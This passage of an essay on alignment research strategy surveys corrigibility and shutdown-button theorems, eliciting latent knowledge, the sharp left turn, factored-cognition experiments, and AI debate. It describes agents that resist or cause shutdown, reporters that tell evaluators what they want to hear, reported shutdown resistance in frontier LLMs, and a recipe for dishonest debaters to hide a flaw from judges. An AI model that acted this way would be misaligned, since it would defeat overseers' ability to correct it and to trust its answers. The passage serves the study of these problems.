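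The best alignment example of all three comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 that made alignment theory its main focus in 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out MIRI's technical agenda, which had three main areas: agents that reliably pursue the goals they are given, agents that tolerate errors in their own design, and ways to specify good goals. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes an introduction that treats all three areas as challenges "we must meet", so the agenda was conjunctive in the terms used here.

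*What technical problems is MIRI working on?* explains that MIRI chose its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the whole task were much easier. MIRI usually made the task easier by assuming unlimited computing power, and it could also simplify the goal, for instance to making as many diamonds as possible. If a problem remains unsolved after these simplifications, nobody understands it well enough to state a solution, even one that would need far too much computing power to run.

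Asking whether a part could be solved with unlimited computing power identifies parts that researchers are confused about, which aren't necessarily infeasible. The question is still a useful test, because a part that has no solution even with unlimited computing power has none in practice either. A part that does have such a solution may still be impossible in practice, so finding one settles much less than showing that none exists.

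One of the six papers supporting the agenda was *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong (2015). A corrigible AI system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. The paper reduced this to a toy problem about a button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, ensure that any new agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise do its work well.

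An agent that scores more by carrying on than by shutting down has an incentive to avoid being shut down, while one that scores more by shutting down has an incentive to press its own shutdown button. Armstrong's *utility indifference* tries to make the two scores equal by giving the agent a bonus for being shut down, just large enough to make up for the work it will not get to do.

Suppose the agent runs a factory and expects to score 10 if it carries on and 0 if it shuts down. It therefore receives a bonus of 10 when somebody presses the button. It now expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to fight over the button, but it also has no reason to look after it. If using the copper in the button's wiring would raise its score to 10.01, the agent will take it. It will also build helpers that ignore the button if those are slightly cheaper.

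One way of calculating the bonus also gives the agent a reason to make people press the button. Suppose the factory is equally likely to go well, for a score of 10, or badly, for a score of 0, and the bonus matches the average score in the cases where nobody presses the button. If the agent can arrange for people to press the button whenever things go badly, that average rises from 5 to 10, and the bonus then raises the score in the bad cases to 10 as well. A different calculation removes this flaw but leaves the agent as indifferent to the wiring as before.

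Soares and colleagues were right to conclude that none of the proposals they examined met all the requirements, and to leave the problem open. Their counterexamples showed in a few pages, without years of failed attempts, that utility indifference was not a full solution. The counterexamples gave very little evidence about whether some other construction would work.

Counterexamples can also undo good news. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that, under certain conditions, an AI system that is unsure what its human wants will let the human switch it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives cases in which such a system resists because its designers made a mistake in its reward function. The theorems remained true, but they assumed a system programmed without errors of that kind, and the point of a shutdown button is to work when something else has gone wrong.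 The theorems had shown that an easier component was feasible. (Years later, researchers working on debate, a plan in which AI systems argue before a human judge, lost a promising design to a counterexample known as obfuscated arguments.)

### Theorems that name the assumption to drop

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about agents that are meant to obey a shutdown button, leave it alone and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The theorems show that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

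This is a simplified version of the argument. To keep an agent from meddling with the button, we might want it to have no preference between shutting down early and running on, whatever it would make by running on. It then has no preference between an early shutdown and making 10 diamonds, or between an early shutdown and making 20. If the agent values two outcomes exactly equally whenever it has no preference between them, then 10 diamonds and 20 diamonds are both exactly as good as an early shutdown, and so exactly as good as each other. The agent leaves the button alone, but it is useless because it has no reason to make 20 diamonds rather than 10.

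The theorem's crucial assumption is *completeness*, which holds that for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or values them equally. Many people seem to violate it. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music usually still can't choose when the law firm adds £100 to the salary, though the extra money would decide it if they valued the two careers equally. Thornley proposes building agents with similar gaps in their preferences. These agents would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so they could prefer 20 diamonds to 10 and still not care when they shut down. Thornley and colleagues have since used a specially designed reward to train simple agents towards this pattern, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). They used the theorem to identify which assumption to drop, though the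 agents they trained are far from powerful.

Other theorems suggest different ways around an impossibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, can shut itself down for a reward of zero, and can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the previous maximum. No single reward function of this kind can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every such environment. The paper suggests replacing the single reward with several separate values in a strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh obeying the shutdown button.

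*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives up more. Its title lists what its agents need: uncertainty about what the human wants, gaps in their own preferences, and some values that outrank any amount of others.

Researchers can also change the requirements. Thornley's version of the problem forbids the agent to cause a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement, because it might be good for an agent about to cause a catastrophe to encourage people to switch it off, and requires obedience only in specified circumstances. *Human Control* (2023) counts an agent as solving a shutdown problem if the human's expected utility from the interaction is not negative. These are different components with the same name, and one may be feasible while another isn't, so calling the component impossible is of little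 use without saying which version is meant.

A theorem has the same effect as the failure of several approaches in the five-approach example, but nobody has to try each one. It should make researchers less confident that the original component is feasible and more interested in approaches that avoid the theorem's assumptions. How much confidence they should lose depends on whether they can do without those assumptions. Researchers seeking Hilbert's decision procedure had no acceptable assumption to drop, and the programme ended. Completeness looks much easier to drop, although some decision theorists argue that agents without it will make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards.

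A correct proof can also fail to apply to the systems we care about. All these theorems concern idealised agents with well-defined preferences or rewards, and nobody has shown that trained language models closely resemble them. Even so, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) shows that the problem occurs in some of these models.

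### What MIRI's years of work showed

Another part of the agenda was logical uncertainty, the problem of what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016), less than two years after MIRI announced the agenda. They treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a betting market. They defined a good reasoner as one whose prices no trader can exploit, meaning that no strategy a computer can run reasonably fast will make unlimited profits from a limited stake. They constructed an algorithm that meets this definition. It is far too slow to be practical, as one might expect of work that set aside limits on computing power,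 so it doesn't show that a practical version exists. But people had good reason to doubt that anything would meet so strong a definition, and the algorithm removed that doubt. One working construction is stronger evidence than any number of failed attempts, because it proves that the definition can be met.

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new, more engineering-heavy directions. Soares was most excited about an attempt to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than those of machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that this project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

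Soares presented this as a decision to abandon the project, not as a finding that it was impossible. He didn't know whether it had failed because the team carried it out badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. He supported stopping partly because alignment research has a deadline, and he argued that a team moving too slowly to meet it is better off giving up and trying something else. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff kept trying to rescue the project while others left or explored new ideas, which is roughly what people should do under Wu's model when they can't tell a bad approach from a hard problem.

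The verdict also covered only the 2017 directions. MIRI continued its earlier work on agent foundations, and in the same update it named two new frameworks from that work as its most interesting public results of the year.

By its strategy update of early 2024, MIRI had reached a much broader conclusion, that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It put policy and communication ahead of research. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) repeated that the work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

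These are statements about time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. If a component were certain to be feasible but took 50 years on average, a team with nine years would have about a 16% chance of finishing it. A person could therefore be this pessimistic without believing that any part of alignment is impossible. Soares and Yudkowsky apparently don't believe that, since the same update reports that they want humanity to enhance human intelligence first and then have the smarter people work out alignment, which makes sense only if alignment can be solved.

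A commenter on the 2024 update objected that nobody had ruled out a solution within ten years. By the commenter's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to the problem, and many of them thought about it in the same basic way. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, because they all took absolute rest for granted. While they held that assumption, progress may well have looked impossible.

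The objection is strong if the question is feasibility. Fifteen attempts that share an assumption may amount to only three or four independent ones. If each independent approach had a 25% chance of succeeding on a feasible problem, four failures would lower a 40% chance of feasibility only to about 17%. The objection is weaker against MIRI's change of course, because that decision depends on how likely a breakthrough is in the time available. The commenter would reply that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as it did for Einstein in 1905. That is true, but historians mostly remember the problems that were solved, so such examples don't show how likely an unsolved problem is to be solved.

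MIRI also described most of the field as working on topics that had little to do with the core difficulties, or that assumed them away. If that is right, most of the field's years of work shouldn't count as time spent on the core problems, and its lack of progress is almost no evidence about whether those problems have solutions.

How much MIRI's own lack of success should count against its agenda depends on how long a solution would be expected to take if one were possible, which the record doesn't show. Suppose an observer in 2013 gave a typical component of the agenda a 40% chance of being feasible. Four years of unsuccessful work, up to the change of direction in 2017, would lower that to 31% if the observer had expected a solution to take ten years, and to 8% if the observer had expected two. A small group with no precedent had little basis for choosing between those expectations, so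 its failures should not have changed anyone's estimate much.

The 2017 directions are even harder to learn from, because MIRI kept most of that research private. Outsiders know that a few capable people lost hope, but not which approaches they tried or where each one failed. MIRI spent far less time on the shutdown problem after 2015, yet the field learned more about whether it could be solved. Soares and colleagues had published exact requirements and shown how their best construction failed to meet them, which gave Thornley and others something definite to prove theorems about.

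## How can researchers tell which part is most likely to be impossible?

Nobody has a reliable way to tell. The best sign is that one proposal after another has failed at the same part for the same reason, provided researchers can state that reason clearly enough for others to check.

The sorting rule needs a chance of failure for every component, but too few alignment agendas have been finished to estimate those chances. Researchers instead have to argue about which part will fail, and experienced people reach different answers about the same agendas.

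### Christiano's worst-case method

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has written out a procedure for finding such parts. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, looks for a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with the AI deceiving people and resisting correction. The algorithm also has to be competitive, meaning that it costs only a little more than training that ignores the problem. He alternates between two jobs, proposing algorithms and attacking them:

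1. Propose an algorithm, which can start as a rough idea.
2. Look for a plausible case in which it fails, preferably one that defeats every version of the idea.
3. If no case comes to mind, fill in more of the algorithm's details, which makes it easier to attack.
4. If a case does come to mind, fill in more of the case's details. If it turns out to contradict itself, or something we know about the world, throw it out.
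5. If the case holds up, change the algorithm to deal with it, or drop the algorithm.

An algorithm that still holds up when worked out in full detail is ready for experiments. If every algorithm fails and Christiano can't think of another, he looks for what the failures have in common. He also considers a clear explanation of why alignment might be impossible a success.

He treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, but step 4 can still rule some out. He once imagined an AI that predicts a video by simulating the world atom by atom, then noticed that the story was impossible as told, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But an AI with a simpler and equally alien model of the world would cause the same trouble, so he couldn't dismiss the problem.

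He focuses on the worst case because a method that depends on people being able to outsmart the AI may stop working soon after the AI overtakes them, with little warning. This approach is also quick, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than predicting how it will behave in practice. In 2021 he guessed there was a 25 to 50% chance of finding an algorithm that holds up in the worst case.

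### Three rounds in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) play this game at length in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, with a "builder" who proposes training strategies and a "breaker" who attacks them. The problem, ELK for short, is how to train an AI to report what it knows, including things people can't check for themselves.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One model, the *predictor*, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one.

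The video would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have got the video right without calculating that the screen would be there, so the information must be somewhere inside it. The builder therefore wants to train a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

In the first round, the builder trains the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hopes it will also answer honestly in hard ones. The breaker describes two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* reports, in human terms, what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers in every easy case, so the training data can't favour either. With the screen in place, the direct translator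 answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

In round two, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while somebody watching the video checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that copies the watcher then gets the answer wrong in training.

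The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much better watcher, one who checks all hundred. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. The builder could have AI assistants teach people that physics. But this might not be competitive, because training a network to predict something can take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain it.

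Even if people could directly adopt the most accurate model of the world, it might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then they couldn't use it to answer questions about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues call this further difficulty *ontology mismatch*.

In round three, the builder stops trying to improve the data and penalises complicated reporters instead. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

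The breaker points out that the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the human model takes a million lines of code and the dictionary for a small predictor takes a thousand, the penalty favours the direct translator. But if the dictionary grows in proportion to the predictor, a predictor ten thousand times as large needs a dictionary of ten million lines, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

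The builder did better with some other penalties. One penalizes the reporter for computing time, which may favor the direct translator because it can reuse work the predictor has already done. Another penalizes inconsistent answers across cases. A human simulator might report tampering in one of two nearly identical cases and not in the other, because a person could see it in only one. The breaker answered that a reporter could learn to look consistent, but Christiano and colleagues thought this argument was far from conclusive and did not rule out either penalty.

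### What a surviving counterexample shows

A counterexample that survives scrutiny shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work. The strategy may still work, because the case may be rare or never arise. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

Worst-case ELK and ELK that works well enough in practice are therefore different components. Researchers whose agenda promises a guarantee need the worst-case version and should rate it as very risky. If the agenda only has to make deception rarer, they could study experimentally how often training produces human simulators.

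As with the shutdown button, one counterexample doesn't rule out other strategies. The evidence is stronger when nearly the same bad reporter defeats several strategies in a row, as it did here. The strategies in the first two rounds differed in who labelled the data and how much help the labellers had, but they all judged the reporter only by its answers. Christiano and colleagues concluded that a solution would probably also have to use information about how the reporter arrives at its answers.

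Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a version of this, using exact definitions to formalize the breaker's move from round one. Suppose the evaluator's feedback is correct throughout training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A system that aims to be honest and a system that aims to give the answers the evaluator would approve then score equally well in training. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce either, so it can't guarantee honesty.

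The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't apply to methods that favour one system over the other, and a method that penalises complexity or inspects the model's internal workings may well do so. The proof also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, so it doesn't address ontology mismatch. The theorem therefore rules out one approach to ELK but doesn't resolve the problem ARC was concentrating on in 2021.

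Playing the game also changed ARC's view of which part was hardest. Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. Several of their penalties then seemed to handle the simplest version of this problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. They couldn't say whether matching the AI's concepts to human ones made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at about 50%.

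These are very wide margins for people who had just examined the problem more closely than almost anyone. A ranking that depends on whether a component has a 40% or a 50% chance of success is claiming a precision that nobody has. (ARC's next attempt, in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, kept the vault and looked for a way to distinguish a diamond that really stays from one that only appears to.)

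### Soares and Christiano on the hard part

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI published his reactions to about a dozen alignment plans and argued that most of them avoid the same central difficulty. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, while its good behaviour will not. He calls this the *sharp left turn* and compares it to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but humans eventually became clever enough to invent birth control.

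Soares asked whether each plan would help keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through that turn. He had two doubts about ELK. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, just as most human technology is stored in culture and not in genes. In that case the developers couldn't easily train out bad behaviour. Second, the AI's concepts might change so fast that the reporter could no longer read them.

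He did think John Wentworth was working on the real problem by looking for concepts that any capable mind would share. He said the same of a few researchers connected with MIRI. He also thought that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, could help if it became far more ambitious.

Christiano replied in the comments that Soares was relying on a rough intuition about where the hard part lies. He recommended finding the hardest problems one can state concretely and working on those, while expecting others to turn up later. He would not become very pessimistic about an approach until he could see fairly concretely where it gets stuck.

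Wentworth objected that this fails automatically if making the problem concrete is the hard part. Christiano replied that a difficulty can be concrete without being formal, as long as people can give examples of it, show how it defeats particular approaches, say where it will appear when they divide up the problem, and change their minds if it doesn't appear there. The sharp left turn would meet this standard if people had watched many plausible approaches fail and then introduced the idea to explain what the failures had in common. In his view they hadn't, because existing approaches fail for more basic reasons. Wentworth largely accepted the reply.

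The best argument for taking Soares seriously is that a shared weakness could make many agendas fail together. If ten agendas each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same component, and it has a 10% chance of working, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 10%. Researchers who work only on difficulties they can already state could miss such a component, much as the epidemiologists in the first section rarely measured what their data didn't contain.

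Outsiders can't check Soares's judgement. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that his own plans hardly deal with a sharp left turn, but he thought one was unlikely and had struggled to understand why Soares expected it. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view about a 20% chance of being right. Another commenter objected to the analogy with evolution, pointing out that people still make friends and tell stories as their distant ancestors did, so much of their behaviour carried over to the modern world. AI developers can also choose what their systems learn from, whereas evolution involved no such choice.

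Christiano's standard has a better record on this evidence. Because ARC described the human simulator exactly, other people could turn it into a theorem and identify which methods avoid it. But his standard can rank only the difficulties that someone has described, and failing to describe a danger doesn't make it less likely.

A vague warning can be a reason to doubt an agenda, but it doesn't help a team decide what to do next. Suppose Soares is right, and an agenda has a further necessary component that nobody yet knows how to work on. The agenda's chance of success falls, perhaps by a lot, but the best order for the other components stays the same, because the sorting rule depends only on each one's own chance of failure and the effort it takes. For the warning to affect the order of work, the team has to add "find out whether the sharp left turn is real" to the list as a separate task.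 Anyone who gives the sharp left turn a 20% chance of being real, as Ngo did, should think that task valuable, since an answer either way could change which agendas are worth working on.

### Vectoring

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, has a method for ordinary research projects, which he calls *vectoring*. Miranda (2026), who teaches it, says to find the one assumption whose failure would make the whole project fail, and to test it first with the experiment that answers the question with the least work. Everything else is done in the simplest way that works, such as borrowing code or labelling ten examples by hand.

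To find that assumption, Miranda charts every open question by how important it is and how much is known about it. The next question to test should be both important and unknown, and narrow enough to give a first answer within a week or two. Miranda recommends going back to the chart every week.

One of his examples is a 2023 paper he wrote with Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo. Researchers had reported that language models gain some abilities quite suddenly as they get larger. The three coauthors suspected that the jumps came from how people measured the abilities. The cause could be the scoring rule, too few test questions, or too few model sizes.

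The researchers started by changing the scoring rule, because that meant altering only the last step of the evaluation. Writing new test questions could mean hiring speakers of another language and checking their work, and adding model sizes meant training more large models at a million dollars or more each.

The scoring rule was a plausible explanation because it can make steady improvement on single words look like a leap. Suppose an answer is ten words long and counts only if every word is right, and that errors are independent. A model that gets 80% of words right then scores 11%, one that gets 90% right scores 35%, and one that gets 99% right scores 90%.

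Miranda says that all three possible causes mattered and that the scoring rule came first because it was the easiest to test. He is in effect roughly estimating the probability of failure per unit of effort. This suits a project in which every important question has a version that can be tested in a week. It is riskier in alignment, where "the biggest risk we can test this week" can turn into "whatever we can test this week", and researchers would never get to a problem like the sharp left turn. The chart also records what the team already believes is important and unknown, so it can't correct a mistaken belief. And the example comes from a finished paper whose idea worked, so the right first step is easy to recognise in hindsight.

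### Where the ratings go wrong

Whichever method a team uses, somebody still has to judge how likely each component is to fail. Three errors are easy to make.

Unfamiliar work tends to look impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano recalls that the project had seemed much harder ten years earlier, and that he would have given it a far lower chance of success. He thinks much of his progress since then was rediscovering things other people already knew, so his early pessimism came partly from what he hadn't yet learned. A team can reduce this error by spending a few days on each part before rating any of them, or by asking people who already work on them.

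Familiar problems tend to look solvable. Everyone who trains models has dealt with wrong labels, so these can seem like a nuisance, less worrying than alien concepts. Christiano and colleagues noticed that a single human mistake in the training data would favour the human simulator, which copies the mistake, but they left most of that problem to an appendix. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that is fully capable in their sense will be dishonest, whereas with perfect feedback in training, dishonesty is only a possibility. At least in this idealised setting, wrong labels are a worse problem than alien concepts.

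People are also lenient about the assumption their own agenda depends on. Before ELK, Christiano worked on *iterated amplification*, in which a person and AI assistants break a hard task into pieces small enough for the person to judge. Critics objected early on that some tasks don't break up this way, such as translating between two languages when each person involved knows only one. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Shah asked Christiano why this sort of objection later persuaded him to look for another algorithm when it hadn't before.

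Christiano said he had probably known of a way amplification could fail since finishing an early post about it. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it could plausibly work without too many big changes. By the standard he later published, he should have gone back to look for a fix or a new algorithm once he knew how it could fail.

Critics have favourite problems too. Soares's employer, MIRI, had spent years on the kind of difficulty he accused others of missing. But he was also critical of his own side, and expected the MIRI-supported work he praised to need about a century at its current pace.

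The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the builder look for ways the method could fail, then check how much the difference between their ratings matters. In the invented agenda from the second section, suppose a critic gives the search method a 25% chance of success and its proponent gives it 50%. Based on the proponent's estimate, the team would work on the application first. If the critic is right, that order takes 22.7 months on average instead of 21.3, and the whole agenda has a 15.75% chance of success rather than the 31.5% the proponent believes. The proponent's optimism would then delay the team by only about six weeks on average if it was going to pursue the agenda anyway, but possibly by years if it would otherwise have chosen a different one.

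## Can the riskiest part be tested before the rest exists?

Researchers can often test the riskiest part first if something else can stand in for the parts that don't exist yet. Two alignment agendas depended on AI systems that could divide up a hard problem sensibly or argue one side of a question competently. No AI system could do either in 2018, so researchers tested the central assumption of each agenda with people instead. They learned more about how the plans could fail than about whether they would work.

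The two agendas are iterated amplification, which Christiano worked on before ELK, and AI safety via debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes them as closely related, because both reduce a question that is too hard for a person to smaller ones that a person can handle.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Amplification depends on *factored cognition*, which means solving a complex thinking task by splitting it into small pieces that people can work on without knowing the whole task. Someone working on one piece of a physics problem shouldn't need to know that the problem is about physics. If this is possible, developers could train an AI to imitate ten minutes of careful human work, then organise thousands of copies into a far more capable system. Ought, a research non-profit, set out to test whether factored cognition is possible.

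Goldhaber and Evans describe an early attempt from the autumn of 2018 in *solving math problems by relay*. They recruited 103 programmers to work on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require mathematical insight and working code. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle, with access to a shared set of notes and code, then handed it over to someone new.

The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. The work went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

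The relay's score of four out of 40 is less damning than it sounds, because 48 hours is only 72 minutes per puzzle, and a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90. Fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer, so those puzzles got at most 50 minutes each. Many chains therefore stopped before one competent programmer would have finished. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players. Goldhaber later commented that the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor result, and that there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition.

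The relay also didn't match factored cognition, the method it was meant to test, very closely. Every player could see the original puzzle and all the notes, whereas in factored cognition the work branches and each worker sees only one branch. Ought built software for experiments with this branching structure in 2019.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

By then Ought had also switched from splitting up the work to splitting up the job of checking an expert's work. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested this with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built the best case for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it.

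Each judge saw one step of the argument, without seeing the review, and estimated how likely the step was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The experiment covered about 50 reviews and collected 2,722 judgements.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
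| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, about four per argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data, so the bottom row is less encouraging than it looks, even though ten of the eleven claims that passed were true. Two other reasonable settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55% for the separate steps, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The results change this much with the settings because the judges disagreed widely about the same step.

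Ought reviewed each of its mistakes and found that in eight of the nine cases where a false claim got through, judges had failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. One such claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review would have known this, but the clues were scattered through it and a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters. This is a real problem for factored cognition, because the meaning of a part can depend on the whole. Other mistakes had more ordinary causes, such as errors by the experts who built the arguments, which contributed to eight of the twelve cases where a true claim failed.

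Ought hoped that larger trees would do better, since each step could be simpler. The experiment couldn't show this, because there were too few reviews for the difference between 65% and 69% to be meaningful. When every step has to pass, each added step is also another chance for a true claim to be rejected. If judges accept a valid step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps passes 66% of the time, and one with 20 steps passes only 12% of the time. To use larger trees, Ought would have needed much more reliable judges or a rule that didn't require every step to pass.

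By late 2019 Ought was trying to get language models to do the splitting, and it later moved all its work on factored cognition to language models. Evans announced the film-review results on LessWrong, and a reader of the post asked what had happened to the experiments and what that implied about alignment plans of this kind.

Ought's experiments gave little evidence about the assumption they were testing. Amplification might need trees with thousands of steps, and the trees in these experiments had about four. Any disappointing result could be blamed on small trees, untrained workers or poor instructions, so it's hard to think of one that would have made Ought give up the assumption. The experiments did teach Ought how to run better experiments.

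### AI safety via debate

In the second agenda, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each is trained to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the plan on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, training the systems to win should also train them to be honest.

One of their examples shows how a debate could settle a question the judge couldn't answer alone. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a trillion. The judge can't count them, so Alice also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 40 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge can check that,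 and if Alice lied at the start, the check will show that her final claim is false.

Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters could use this kind of procedure to answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than the class the judge could solve alone. But the result requires Bob to know which half is wrong every time, and the proof guarantees this by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power.

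The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" replaced the human judge with an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to name its false digit in advance and stick to it, and 74.4% when it could switch digits.

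Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they wanted debaters who think better than the judge, but no such systems existed for most tasks, so they used debaters who could see more. That was a sensible way to start, but the experiment was unlikely to expose the problem that later caused the most trouble, which is that in a hard debate the honest side may know its opponent is wrong but be unable to find the error. In the experiment, the honest program could always see the digit.

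### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. A typical problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team avoided heavily mathematical problems because it was already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics.

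At first the team planned to show transcripts to large numbers of online workers and measure whether debate helped them. It dropped that plan after finding that even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate often got it wrong. It instead set a much higher bar, requiring judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Barnes and colleagues also described what would count as a negative result, which had no equivalent in Ought's experiments. Ideally, it would be a clearly stated problem showing why debate is impossible for some class of questions.

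The team ran debates, looked for why they failed, changed the rules and tried again. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so the new rules narrowed each round to one disputed claim. The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't have to spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent challenged.

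The team's answer was *cross-examination*. The honest debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who wouldn't know which meaning would be convenient later. This should be easy with AI systems, but people can't be copied, so the human debaters had to replay part of the debate whenever an answer came as a surprise. The team had to trust them not to abuse this.

The team couldn't fix one problem. Beth Barnes was arguing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was sure that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for a different answer using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and she couldn't find the mistake in that argument. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if nobody could fault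 it.

### One flaw that nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often create this situation on purpose, and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

A simplified version of their recipe goes like this. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement that nobody can check, such as "the googolth digit of pi is even", and gives an argument with two steps:

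1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If the digit is even, step 2 is false, because F is false. If the digit is odd, step 1 is false, and step 2 counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. Bob can know all this and still not know which step to challenge.

Alice can defend each step with two more of the same kind. That gives her four steps with one flaw, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 steps and still only one flaw. A digit of pi would look suspicious in a real debate. The debaters at OpenAI picked statements that were relevant to the question and sounded like something an honest person would say.

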